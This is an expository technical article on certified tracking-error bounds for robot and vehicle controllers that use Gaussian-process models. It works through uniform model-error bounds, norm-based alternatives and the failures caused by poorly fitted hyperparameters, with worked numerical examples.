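# Certified tracking-error bounds for learned controllers: model uncertainty, sample placement and feedback gain

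## The control problem and the learned model

A tracking controller is an algorithm that makes a machine follow a prescribed path. In a robot joint, it takes the angle and speed from sensors and computes the motor torque many times a second. This would be routine with an exact equation for the joint, but part of the equation is missing because gearbox friction is hard to describe mathematically and the arm may carry a load that nobody has weighed. A controller can supply the missing part with a model learned from measurements. That model will also be somewhat wrong, so the joint will deviate from its path. A certified tracking-error bound is a limit on this deviation that engineers can compute before the machine runs, together with a proof that, with a stated probability, the error will fall below the limit and stay there.

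The same difficulty arises in systems other than robot arms. *Gaussian Processes in Control* (Lederer, 2023) describes exoskeletons for patients recovering from a stroke, where the elastic actuators are hard to model and the patient is even harder to model. The problem is milder for a drone in an aggressive manoeuvre or a car near the limit of its tyres' grip, because their equations are good in ordinary operation and fail only outside it.

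### The system and the control law

For a single joint with angle q, moment of inertia J and motor torque τ, Newton's law reads J q̈ = τ − (friction + load torque). Dividing by J, and writing x₁ for the angle, x₂ for the speed and u for τ/J, gives

ẋ₁ = x₂

ẋ₂ = f(x) + u

A dot means a rate of change over time, and x = (x₁, x₂) is the state. The unknown function f is the joint's acceleration from everything except the motor. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) covers this class of systems, which includes many mechanical systems.

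The class assumes that the engineer knows how strongly the input acts, which for the joint means knowing J. A heavy payload changes J as well as the load torque. Umlauft (2020), in *Safe Learning Control for Gaussian Process Models*, allows an unknown factor g(x) in front of u and proves that the tracking error still stays bounded if the gain is high enough. To calculate the bound, however, Umlauft has to assume that g is known. The justification is that first principles usually give the inertia of a mechanical system quite accurately.

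The path is a reference x_d(t) for the angle, with speed ẋ_d and acceleration ẍ_d. The tracking error e has a position part e₁ = x₁ − x_d and a velocity part e₂ = x₂ − ẋ_d. Control engineers often fold the two into one number, the filtered error

r = λe₁ + e₂

where λ is a positive constant that the designer picks. The reason for this particular combination appears when r is zero. Then e₂ = −λe₁, and since e₂ is the rate of change of e₁, the position error decays exponentially at rate λ. A controller that holds r at zero therefore takes care of position and velocity together.

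The control law is

u = −μ(x) + ẍ_d − k_c r − λe₂

- −μ(x) cancels the unknown f(x) as far as the learned prediction μ(x) allows. Cancelling the nonlinear part of a system and applying a linear controller to the rest is known as feedback linearization.
- ẍ_d supplies the acceleration that the path itself demands. Without it the joint would lag behind on every curve even with no error to correct.
- −k_c r pushes the filtered error back towards zero. The feedback gain k_c sets how hard.
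- −λe₂ removes a leftover: the rate of change of r contains a term λe₂, and this cancels it.

The two feedback terms sum to −k_cλe₁ − (k_c + λ)e₂. This is an ordinary proportional-derivative controller, which acts on an error and its rate of change. Only the term −μ(x) depends on learning.

Putting the control law into the system equation leaves

ṙ = f(x) − μ(x) − k_c r

The reference affects the right-hand side only through the state it steers the joint into. The mismatch between the true function and the model drives the filtered error r, and the gain k_c limits it. If the model were perfect, r would decay at rate k_c and the joint would settle onto its path.

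### Gaussian process regression

The model is learned from N samples. Each sample pairs a state xᵢ that the machine has visited with a measurement yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, where the subscript i counts samples, not components. The engineer gets yᵢ by measuring the acceleration and subtracting the known input. Lederer and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ_n² and that the state is measured without noise. They concede that the second assumption is debatable, but argue that acceleration is usually computed from differences between successive speed readings, which makes it far noisier than a direct measurement.

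A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the values of the function at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, the distribution has a mean, commonly zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′ and has nothing to do with the gain k_c. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel

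k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

The signal deviation σ_f sets how far the function typically is from zero. The length scale l sets the distance over which two values remain correlated. Their correlation is 0.61 at a distance of l, 0.14 at 2l and about 0.01 at 3l. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) shows that the ratio σ_f/l governs how steep the functions in the distribution can be. Umlauft gives each coordinate its own length scale, which suits a state consisting of an angle and a speed.

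Regression means conditioning this distribution on the samples. The result is again Gaussian at every point, with posterior mean and posterior variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of measurements, k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each sample, K is the table of kernel values between the samples themselves, and I is the identity matrix. The control law uses the mean as its prediction. The variance is its value without data, k(x, x), minus a second term that gives the reduction due to the samples.

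A small case shows how this works. Let the input be one-dimensional, with σ_f = 1, l = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01, and take two samples: y = 1.0 at x = 0 and y = 0.5 at x = 1. The samples lie one length scale apart, so K + σ_n²I has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.61 off it. At x = 2 the kernel values to the two samples are 0.14 and 0.61. The subtracted term comes to 0.445, which leaves σ² = 0.555 and σ = 0.74. The same calculation at other points gives:

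| x | Distance to nearest sample | μ(x) | σ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The uncertainty is about the size of the noise at the samples. It rises a little between them and steeply beyond them, and two length scales out it is nearly back to 1, its value with no data. Far from the data the prediction falls back to zero, so the controller does not compensate for friction there, however strong it is, and the control law reduces to feedback plus ẍ_d.

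The variance formula does not contain the measurements y, so with the kernel fixed, σ(x) depends on where the samples lie but not on their values. An engineer can therefore calculate how a sample will change σ before taking it. A third sample at x = 2, whatever its value, would reduce σ from 0.74 to 0.10 at x = 2 and from 0.99 to 0.73 at x = 3. In practice, however, σ_f, l and σ_n are usually fitted to the same data by maximising the likelihood of the measurements, and a badly fitted length scale will make both μ(x) and σ(x) wrong.

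Other learning methods, most obviously neural networks, can also supply a prediction for the control law. Adaptive controllers built on neural networks have proofs that the error stays bounded, but Umlauft objects that a network has no built-in measure of its own precision, so those proofs don't establish how large the error may get. Lederer adds that deep networks may need hundreds of thousands of samples even for simple control problems, where a few dozen can be enough for a GP.

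### Lyapunov functions and ultimate bounds

Nonlinear differential equations rarely have solutions that anyone can write down, and here part of the equation is unknown anyway. Lyapunov's method gets around this. Instead of solving for the error, it follows an energy-like function V of the error that is zero at zero error and positive everywhere else:

V(0) = 0, and V(e) > 0 for e ≠ 0

If V decreases along every motion, so that V̇ < 0 whenever e ≠ 0, then the error must shrink to zero. A marble in a bowl with friction comes to rest at the bottom for the same reason, and we can conclude this without computing its path.

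For the control law above the natural choice is V = r²/2. With a perfect model, V̇ = rṙ = −k_c r², which is negative unless r is already zero. (Strictly, r²/2 is an energy for r alone. It also vanishes for errors with e₂ = −λe₁, so getting from a small r to a small e takes a further step.)

With an imperfect model this argument no longer works all the way down. While r is large the feedback outweighs the model error and V falls. Once r is small, the model error may push as hard as the feedback pulls, and nothing guarantees a further decrease. So the guarantee has to be weaker than convergence to zero. It is called ultimate boundedness: there is a number b > 0 such that for every starting size a > 0 there is a time T, which may depend on a and b, with

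‖e(t₀)‖ ≤ a ⇒ ‖e(t)‖ ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T

However large the error is at the start, after some time it is at most b and stays so, and b is called an ultimate bound. The certified error set is the set of errors that the closed loop (machine and controller together) provably enters and stays in, with probability at least 1 − δ. For learned controllers, the starting error cannot be arbitrary, because the guarantee on the model covers only a limited region of states and the motion has to remain inside it.

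Proving an error bound is preferable to running the controller and measuring the error, partly because the run can be dangerous. If the model is poor in some region, the first sign may be a collision, and Lederer and colleagues have in mind robots that work next to people. A trial also covers only the paths it tests. Collecting data can be circular too. In Umlauft's aircraft example, measuring air drag accurately requires flying, which requires a controller that already works. With a bound computed beforehand, an engineer can compare the certified error with the clearance available and, if the error is too large, change the gain or collect more data before running the controller.

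The certified tracking error is roughly the model error bound, η(x), divided by the feedback gain. With probability 1 − δ, |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) at all states in the region at once. The bound grows with σ(x).

GP-based adaptive controllers, which update their model while the machine runs, came before guarantees of this kind. Umlauft reviewed that work and found a proof that the state stays bounded, but no value for the bound. Umlauft, Hirche and others at the Technical University of Munich published on feedback linearization with GPs in 2017. In 2019, Lederer and colleagues added a model error bound whose constants an engineer can calculate, and used it to guarantee tracking performance.

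Recent papers use this approach. *Streaming Generated Gaussian Process Experts for Online Learning and Control* (2025) applies an error bound of the same form to robot-type systems whose model grows during operation, and *Dual-quaternion learning control for autonomous vehicle trajectory tracking with safety guarantees* (2026) computes an ultimate bound for vehicles. In *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators*, Giacomuzzo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025) instead add a term to the control law, whose size depends on the GP variance, and prove that the error then goes to zero with high probability. They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints.

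### The running example

Lederer and colleagues test their 2019 bound first on a synthetic system with

f(x) = 1 − sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂))

The −sin x₁ term has the same form as gravity in a pendulum, but the function does not model any particular machine. Its value is always between 0 and 3, so it always pushes in the same direction. The reference position is x_d(t) = 2 sin t and its velocity is 2 cos t, so the target traces a circle of radius 2 in the plane of position and velocity. The gains are k_c = 2 and λ = 1, so the feedback is −2e₁ − 3e₂. The GP has a squared exponential kernel, and the model error bound is to hold over the rectangle −6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, −4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4 with a failure probability of δ = 0.01.

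The training set consists of 81 samples with noise variance 0.01, on a uniform grid over 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. The grid covers the right half of the circle but leaves the left half with no samples. The controller also has more to cancel on the left, where f reaches 2.41 at the leftmost point of the circle, (−2, 0), compared with 0.59 at the rightmost, (2, 0). The leftmost point is two units from the nearest sample, and how far the prediction falls back towards zero over that distance depends on the fitted length scale.

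## A model error bound that holds everywhere at once

Because the posterior is Gaussian, f(x) lies within 2.58σ(x) of the prediction μ(x) with probability 99% at any single state x chosen in advance. Certifying the controller requires a bound that holds at all states simultaneously.

A moving joint passes through infinitely many states, and the Lyapunov argument requires a limit on the model error at all of them. If the errors at different states were independent, the probability that all the intervals hold together would be only 37% for 100 states and about 0.004% for 1,000. Errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, so the real probability is higher, but the single-point interval isn't enough to calculate how much higher. The states also aren't fixed in advance, because the model error pushes the joint off its path, possibly to states where the model is worse.

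The model error bound η(x) therefore has to satisfy

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for all x in the region ) ≥ 1 − δ

with "for all" inside the probability. A function η with this property is a uniform error bound.

### The proof

Lederer and colleagues (2019) derive a uniform bound from three assumptions. The first is that the function f is a random draw from a GP with the same kernel as the regression. The second is that the measurement noise is Gaussian and independent from sample to sample. The third is that f and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that any two values differ by at most a constant (L_f for f, L_k for the kernel) times the distance between the inputs. The proof bounds the error at the points of a grid, then uses Lipschitz continuity to extend the bound to the points between them.

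The proof uses a grid of M points, spaced so that every state in the region lies within a distance τ of at least one of them. The grid exists only in the proof. It is unrelated to the 81 training samples, and the model is never numerically evaluated on it.

The argument for the grid points comes from Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, who wanted to find the maximum of an unknown function by trial. For a standard Gaussian variable z and any c > 0,

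P(z > c) = e^(−c²/2) ∫ e^(−c(z−c)) · (2π)^(−1/2) e^(−(z−c)²/2) dz ≤ ½ e^(−c²/2)

where the integral runs from c to infinity. The first factor inside it is at most 1 there, and the second integrates to one half. Counting both tails and setting z = (f(x) − μ(x))/σ(x) and c = √β gives, at each grid point,

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| > √β σ(x) ) ≤ e^(−β/2)

Next comes the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. The error therefore exceeds √β σ(x) somewhere on the grid with probability at most M e^(−β/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for β gives

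β = 2 log(M/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm.

It remains to cover the states between grid points. Let x be any state and x′ a grid point within τ of it. Going from x to x′ changes f by at most L_f τ. It changes the prediction by at most L_μ τ, where L_μ is the Lipschitz constant of μ, and it changes σ by at most some amount ω(τ). Adding these up,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ L_f τ + √β σ(x′) + L_μ τ ≤ √β σ(x) + γ

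γ = (L_f + L_μ)τ + √β ω(τ)

This is the bound η(x) = √β σ(x) + γ. The two new quantities follow from the kernel and the data:

L_μ ≤ L_k √N ‖(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹ y‖

ω(τ) ≤ √( 2τL_k (1 + N ‖(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹‖ max k) )

The second one contains a square root because the proof first bounds the change in the posterior variance σ², which is at most a constant times τ. The change in σ is at most the square root of the change in σ².

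### What β and γ come to

In the running example, where δ = 0.01, Lederer and colleagues chose τ = 10⁻⁸. A grid with that spacing over the 10-by-8 region has about 10⁹ × 8·10⁸ = 8·10¹⁷ points. Then β = 2 log(8·10¹⁹) = 91.7 and √β ≈ 9.6, compared with 2.6 for a single point. Where σ is 0.1, the band is ±0.96 instead of ±0.26.

This is modest given the number of points, because Gaussian tails fall quickly. Covering ten times as many points adds only 2 log 10 ≈ 4.6 to β. As the grid gets finer, √β grows slowly while γ falls quickly, as the next table shows. Its last column takes σ_f = l = 1 for illustration, with the example's 81 samples and noise variance of 0.01.

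| τ | Grid points M | √β | √β ω(τ), the main part of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 8·10⁵ | 6.0 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 8·10⁹ | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8·10¹⁷ | 9.6 | 0.095 |
| 10⁻¹² | 8·10²⁵ | 11.3 | 0.001 |

Coarse grids are useless because the formula for ω(τ) is so loose that γ becomes much larger than the rest of the error band. At τ = 10⁻⁸, γ widens the band about as much as increasing σ by 0.01 would. Reducing τ to 10⁻¹² would nearly eliminate γ but widen the rest of the band by 18%.

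Lederer and colleagues call the resulting safety bound rather conservative and attribute this partly to the failure probability δ of 1%. The formula suggests that δ has little effect. Raising it to 10% would lower √β only from 9.6 to 9.3, and reducing it to one in a million would raise √β to 10.5. The union bound is a more likely cause. Two grid points 10⁻⁸ apart have practically the same model error, yet the union bound counts each as a separate chance of failure. With a length scale of 1, the region holds roughly 80 patches in which f varies more or less independently, and for M = 80 the formula gives √β = 4.2. By this rough estimate, which is not a proof, the grid makes the band about twice as wide as necessary.

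β also grows slowly with the number of state variables. The two-joint arm in the same paper has four state components, each between −π and π, and the same τ and δ give √β ≈ 13. The paper's formula for the number of grid points, (1 + r/τ)^d for a cube with edge r in d dimensions, gives enough points in up to four dimensions. Beyond that, a square grid with the required spacing can need more. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, use (1 + √d r/(2τ))^d, which is correct in any dimension and changes β very little.

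The analysis so far assumes one fixed data set. If the controller keeps adding samples while it runs, the bound has to hold for every version of the model. Srinivas and colleagues get this from a second union bound, over time steps. They divide δ by π²t²/6 at step t, so that the failure probabilities over all steps add up to δ. In the running example, this raises √β from 9.6 to 11.0 at the thousandth step.

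### How steep an unknown function can be

L_f is the one constant in γ that the kernel and the data do not directly supply. In control a simplified physical model often gives a usable value. Where there is none, Lederer and colleagues derive one from the prior. The slope of a GP draw in direction xᵢ is itself a draw from a GP, with kernel ∂²k/∂xᵢ∂xᵢ′, so a limit on the maximum of a GP draw is also a limit on the slope. With probability at least 1 − δ_L, the slope in every direction i stays below

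√(2 log(2d/δ_L)) · sᵢ + 12√(6d) · max{ sᵢ, √(r Lᵢ) }

Here sᵢ is the largest standard deviation of the slope (σ_f/l for the squared exponential kernel), r is the diameter of the region and Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. The second term bounds the expected maximum, and the first allows for draws that exceed it. L_f is the length of the vector of these d bounds.

The slack comes from the second term. For two dimensions and δ_L = 0.01, its numerical factor is 42, compared with 3.5 for the first term. In the running example, the true f is never steeper than 1.03, but the computed L_f was 10 to 100 times too large, so somewhere between 10 and 100. This has little effect on the error bound, because L_f enters it only through the product L_f τ, which is at most about 10⁻⁶ here and far smaller than the √β ω(τ) part of γ. The extra failure probability δ_L matters more, because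 it adds to δ and the guarantee for the example therefore holds with probability 98% rather than 99%.

The method needs a kernel whose draws have continuous slopes, such as the squared exponential kernel. This rules out kernels whose draws are jagged everywhere. In 2021 Lederer and colleagues also used the relation in reverse. If an engineer knows from physics how steep f can be, they can constrain σ_f and l during fitting so that the prior allows for such slopes.

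### The rival assumption: a bounded norm

Another family of bounds treats f as a fixed function instead of a random draw, and assumes that it is not too complicated, as measured by a norm that the kernel defines. For a sum of kernel bumps, g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, zᵢ), with centres zᵢ anywhere in the region, the squared norm is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). These sums and their limits of finite norm make up the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A function that changes quickly over one length scale needs large bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel, and this gives it a large norm. The bounds require that the norm of f is at most B and that the engineer knows B.

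From this, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all x at once,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ( B + R√(2(I_N + 1 + log(1/δ))) ) σ(x)

R measures the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. I_N is the maximum information gain, the most that N noisy measurements could reveal about f. (The formulas for μ and σ use a constant slightly above 1 in place of σ_n².)

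The proof splits the error into a part due to f, which is at most B σ(x), and a part due to the noise, which is at most σ(x) times a random number that does not depend on x. One probability bound on that number therefore covers every state, so the proof uses no grid and no γ.

Srinivas and colleagues gave the first bound of this kind, with the multiplier √(2B² + 300 I_N log³(N/δ)). For R = 1, 81 samples, δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 10, this multiplier is nearly 1,500 for any moderate B. Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier is B + 5.6 in the same case.

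| | f is a draw from the GP | f has norm at most B |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is over | f and the noise | the noise only |
| Noise | independent, Gaussian | tails no heavier than Gaussian, mean zero given the past |
| The engineer supplies | kernel, σ_n, L_f (or δ_L) | kernel, R, B |
| The multiplier of σ(x) grows like | √(log N) | (log N)^((d+1)/2) for the squared exponential kernel |

The growth rates of the multipliers matter when data are plentiful, because the band narrows only if σ falls faster than the multiplier rises. In the first column, the multiplier grows because more samples require a finer grid. For a joint with two state variables, the multipliers grow as (log N)^0.5 and (log N)^1.5.

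Lederer and colleagues have two main objections to the norm-based bounds. One is that the constants are very hard to calculate, so people who use these bounds in control usually substitute heuristic values and lose the guarantee. This is less of a problem for the information gain. Its exact maximum, I_N, is computationally intractable, but Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof uses I_N only as an upper limit on ½ log det(I + K), which an engineer can compute from the samples. The objection does hold for B, because B must be an upper bound on the norm and a finite set of noisy measurements can only provide a lower bound.

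The other objection is that the function space is too small, and that it shrinks as the kernel gets smoother. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a draw from a GP has infinite norm almost surely, because draws are rougher than the functions in the space, so neither family of bounds contains the other. Lederer and colleagues argue that with the squared exponential kernel their assumption covers all continuous functions, which is true only in the sense that draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The draws themselves have derivatives of every order, so friction with a kink at zero speed falls outside both assumptions.

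A third complaint in the 2019 paper is that norm-based bounds rule out Gaussian noise. This applies to the bound of Srinivas and colleagues, which requires the noise to stay within fixed limits, but not to that of Chowdhury and Gopalan.

Proponents of norm-based bounds object to the assumption that f is drawn at random, because a robot joint has one fixed f. The 1% in the Bayesian guarantee is an average over functions that are plausible under the prior, so it means little for a machine that the prior describes badly. Chowdhury and Gopalan use the GP to help design the algorithm but do not assume that f is random.

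However, they still need assumptions about the noise, as does the Bayesian bound. In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) criticise both families for relying on independence or a similar condition. This is a serious problem in control. An engineer who computes acceleration from successive speed readings uses each reading twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the reading errors are independent, neighbouring acceleration errors have a correlation of −0.5. Keeping only samples that share no reading would restore independence but discard half the data.

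On balance, the Bayesian bound is easier to compute, but its reliability depends on how well the prior fits the machine. The norm-based bound applies to the actual f but requires a number B that nobody can measure.

### Tighter bands

Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the norm-based bands considerably. Part of the slack in the older ones came from treating two kinds of uncertainty alike. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights h(x) = (K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k(x), so the noise that gets into it has standard deviation σ_n‖h(x)‖. The rest of the posterior variance, σ²(x) − σ_n²‖h(x)‖², is due to missing data. In the two-sample case of the previous section the split looks like this:

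| x | σ(x) | Part due to noise | Part due to missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (at a sample) | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.012 |
| 2 (one length scale beyond the data) | 0.74 | 0.089 | 0.74 |

σ has two parts, one from missing data and one from noise, whose squares add up to σ². Older bounds multiply all of σ by B plus a noise factor. Teutsch and colleagues multiply only the missing-data part by B and only the noise part by the noise factor. Far from the samples, where noise barely affects the prediction, the noise factor therefore adds little to the bound. For example, with B = 5, R = 1, an information gain of 10 and δ = 0.001, Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier is 11. Splitting σ reduces it to little more than 5 far from the samples, so the band is narrower by a factor of about 2.2.

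This improvement requires the grid again. To keep the two parts separate, Teutsch and colleagues apply the tail bound to the noise term at each state, which gives a statement about one state at a time. They then use the grid to extend it to the region, as in the 2019 proof. The grid widens the band by less than separating the two parts narrows it. In their simulations, with up to 1,000 samples in one to three dimensions, the new band was narrower in every setting than a widely used bound that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori published in 2013, and the advantage grew with the dimension. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and colleagues was up to 7.5% narrower than the new one when samples were few, but its multiplier grows with √N, and it soon became wider as the number of samples increased.

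The method also works with correlated noise, if the engineer can bound the correlations, and with noise that has heavier tails than a Gaussian. But if only the variance of the noise is known, the multiplier grows with √M instead of √(log M). For the running example's grid it would be about 10¹⁰, so keeping the multiplier small on a fine grid depends on the noise having light tails.

A different approach drops probability altogether. Lahr and colleagues assume that f has norm at most B and that the squared noise values add up to at most some energy E. They then ask for the largest value that any function consistent with the data could take at x. The answer looks like a GP band, μ(x) + b σ(x), in which a free parameter s replaces the noise level σ_n and

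b² = B² + E/s² − yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

Every choice of s gives a valid limit, and the best choice at each x gives the exact worst case. The last term lowers the multiplier because fitting the measurements uses up part of the allowance for norm and noise. In the two-sample case, B = 2 and noise values of at most 0.1 (so E = 0.02) give b = 2.2 at s = 0.1. The band is ±0.22 at the first sample and ±1.66 at x = 2, compared with ±2 without data. The limit holds with certainty at each state, and therefore at all of them at once, so no grid is needed.

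A worst-case band can stop improving when data are plentiful. The noise may be anything within the energy limit, including the same bias in every sample, and averaging many nearby samples does not remove a bias. In tests with up to 1,000 samples, Lahr and colleagues found that their band was much narrower than a standard 99% probabilistic bound at first, but then stopped improving while the probabilistic band kept shrinking. The worst-case band looks attractive for a controller trained on a few dozen samples, particularly if the noise is correlated.

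*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) compares closed-form bounds with the best possible band. The paper simulates a quadrotor whose acceleration depends on its tilt angle, with wind as the noise, and scores each method on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the band without any data. With 100 samples, a recent closed-form bound scored 0.70 on average and 2.09 in the worst case, where it was wider than the band without data. Solving an optimization problem at each state, with the same simple limit on the noise, lowered the average to 0.22. Reaching 0 also required a limit on the wind that distinguished horizontal from vertical gusts.

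With 1,000 samples, computing the exact optimum took 303 seconds on average. A gradient method stopped after 100 steps took 5 seconds and scored 0.15, and the closed form took 0.05 seconds and scored 0.71. A Lyapunov proof needs the bound over a whole region of states, so these times add up. This favors √β σ(x) + γ, which is wide but takes almost no time to evaluate at each additional state.

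## When the model error bound does not hold

The proof of the bound √β σ(x) + γ is sound, so whether the bound holds on a real machine depends on its assumptions. The most dangerous assumption is that the kernel's hyperparameters σ_f, l and σ_n are well fitted, because a bad fit can make the error band too narrow where there are no samples to check it against.

### A plausible prior

The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023) point out in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* that the band can have a high probability under the GP and still not contain f if the prior makes f improbable.

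They don't regard this as a severe limitation, because a suitably tuned kernel can make f probable under the prior. Whether the bound holds then depends on how well the hyperparameters are tuned.

The usual likelihood fit maximises

−½ yᵀA⁻¹y − ½ log|A| − (N/2) log 2π, with A = K + σ_n²I

The first term favours priors that fit the measurements, and the second penalises priors flexible enough to fit many other sets of measurements. The proof of the error bound requires a kernel fixed in advance, so it does not cover a kernel fitted to the data. Engineers still use fitted kernels. For example, *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) keeps the fitted values fixed when computing its bounds.

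In the two-sample case from the first section, σ depends strongly on the length scale. At x = 3, two units beyond the data, it is 0.99 with l = 1 and 0.35 with l = 4. Flat measurements also make the fit favour the longer length scale. If both measurements were zero, the first term of the likelihood would vanish and only |A| would matter. |A| is 0.65 for l = 1 and 0.08 for l = 4, which makes the longer length scale 2.8 times as likely, even though neither sample is near x = 3.

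### Samples from half of the state space

In 2021, Lederer and colleagues tested what this can do to the bound. Their function was

f(x) = (1 − tanh(100x₂))x₁

on the region where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −4 and 4. The tanh term switches from −1 to 1 within a few hundredths of x₂ = 0. If x₂ is the speed of a joint, f is practically zero when the joint moves forwards and 2x₁ when it moves backwards, where it reaches ±8.

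Lederer and colleagues compared ordinary likelihood fitting with fitting constrained by known limits on f and its slope. Over 1,000 repetitions, they measured how much of the region had a model error above the bound. All 20 training samples came from the upper half of the region, with x₂ between 0 and 4. The GP had a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, whose draws are rougher than those of the squared exponential kernel. The error bound used δ = 0.01 and τ = 10⁻⁸, with another 0.01 for the probabilistic Lipschitz constant. They plot the violation percentages but don't give the numbers, and conclude that the constraints contribute significantly to the bound's reliability.

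A rough calculation shows how badly the unconstrained fit can go wrong. Nearly all the measurements are zero plus noise, so the likelihood favours a very small σ_f or a very long l. Suppose the fit gives σ_f = 0.1. Since σ(x) cannot exceed σ_f and √β is about 9.5 here, the band is at most ±0.95, ignoring the negligible γ. The prediction in the lower half is about zero, while the true value is 2x₁, so the bound fails wherever x₁ is more than 0.48 from zero, which is 88% of the lower half. At the edge the model error is 8, and the formula would give a band that wide only if δ were about 10⁻¹³⁷² instead of 0.01.

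With a suitable prior, σ(x) would have been large in the lower half, where samples are missing. The certificate would have been loose there, and the engineer would have known where to collect more data. The misled fit is worse because the certificate is wrong while σ(x) stays small, so the engineer has no warning. One sample taken while the joint moves backwards at x₁ = 4 would have a value near 8, which is eighty times σ_f, but an engineer who trusts σ(x) has no reason to take it.

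### Constraining the hyperparameters

The constraints use the relation between a prior and the size of its draws. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, on a region of diameter θ, a draw stays below

f_max = [ √(2 log(1/δ_f)) + 12√(2d log(10.2√(θ/l))) ] σ_f

with probability at least 1 − δ_f. Its slope in each direction stays below a similar expression, with 15.4 in place of 10.2 and σ_f/l in place of σ_f. The engineer supplies the largest value and steepest slope that f is likely to have. The optimiser then accepts only hyperparameters for which these two limits are at least that large, so it can no longer explain flat data by making σ_f tiny.

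In the test, the limits were ±8 for f, 0 to 2 for the slope along x₁ and ±400 for the slope along x₂. With δ_f = 0.5 and l = 1, the formula gives f_max = 46σ_f. For f_max to reach 8, σ_f only has to be at least 0.17, which gives a band of ±1.6, still far too narrow. The slope limit of 400 requires σ_f to be at least 8.2, which makes the band amply wide. (The test's Matérn kernel has different constants, but the conclusion is the same.) The limit on f has so little effect because f_max is a very loose upper limit, so a prior can pass the check even though its draws almost never get near 8. Lederer and colleagues accordingly call the constraints necessary conditions, which don't guarantee that the error bound holds.

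The limits in this test were the exact extremes of the test function, so the constrained fit received information that the samples lacked. An engineer who didn't know about the switch at x₂ = 0 would be unlikely to enter a slope of 400.

A companion test used no data. The function was sin x₁ + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)) on the same region, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. Lederer and colleagues drew σ_f and 1/l at random from exponential distributions with mean 0.05, again 1,000 times. In the constrained version, they redrew any pair that broke the limits. The constraints reduced the violations significantly but couldn't rule them out.

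The comparison overstates the benefit of the constraints because the random priors were so poor. At σ_f = 0.05 the band is about ±0.3 around zero, while f reaches 1.98, so almost any lower limit on σ_f would have helped. Some failures were still possible with the constraints, because the supplied limits were too low (1.5 for the maximum of f, for example) and the check is loose. A prior with σ_f = 0.14 and l = 7 passes the check but gives a band of only ±0.8.

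### Covering a range of length scales

An engineer can use a bound that holds for every plausible hyperparameter value instead of trusting one fitted value. *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models* (Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche, 2018) gives an early version that needs only a set of candidate kernels, but it bounds the mean square error, not the error at all states at once. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) derives the range of plausible hyperparameters from the data and gives a uniform bound.

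They start with a prior over the length scales and update it with the measurements. They then look for a lower limit l′ and an upper limit l″ that enclose the true length scale with high probability, say 95%. For any length scale in between, σ(x) is at most G times the value computed with l′, where G² is the ratio l″/l′, multiplied over all dimensions. This gives

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ G(√β + 2‖y‖/σ_n) σ_l′(x)

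for all x at once, with √β at its largest value over the range. The term 2‖y‖/σ_n allows for the fact that each length scale also gives a different prediction. If the ordinary bound holds with probability 99%, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%.

The extra term makes the formula almost unusable. In the running example the term is about 186, compared with 9.6 for √β. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller value if the predictions differ little across the range. In their experiments, they dropped the theoretical factor, set the scaling factor to 2 and kept only σ_l′. The results therefore support using the shortest plausible length scales, but they don't test the theorem.

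| Data set | Training samples | Violations, standard fit | Violations, σ_l′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | 1% |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ | 50 | 11% | 0% |
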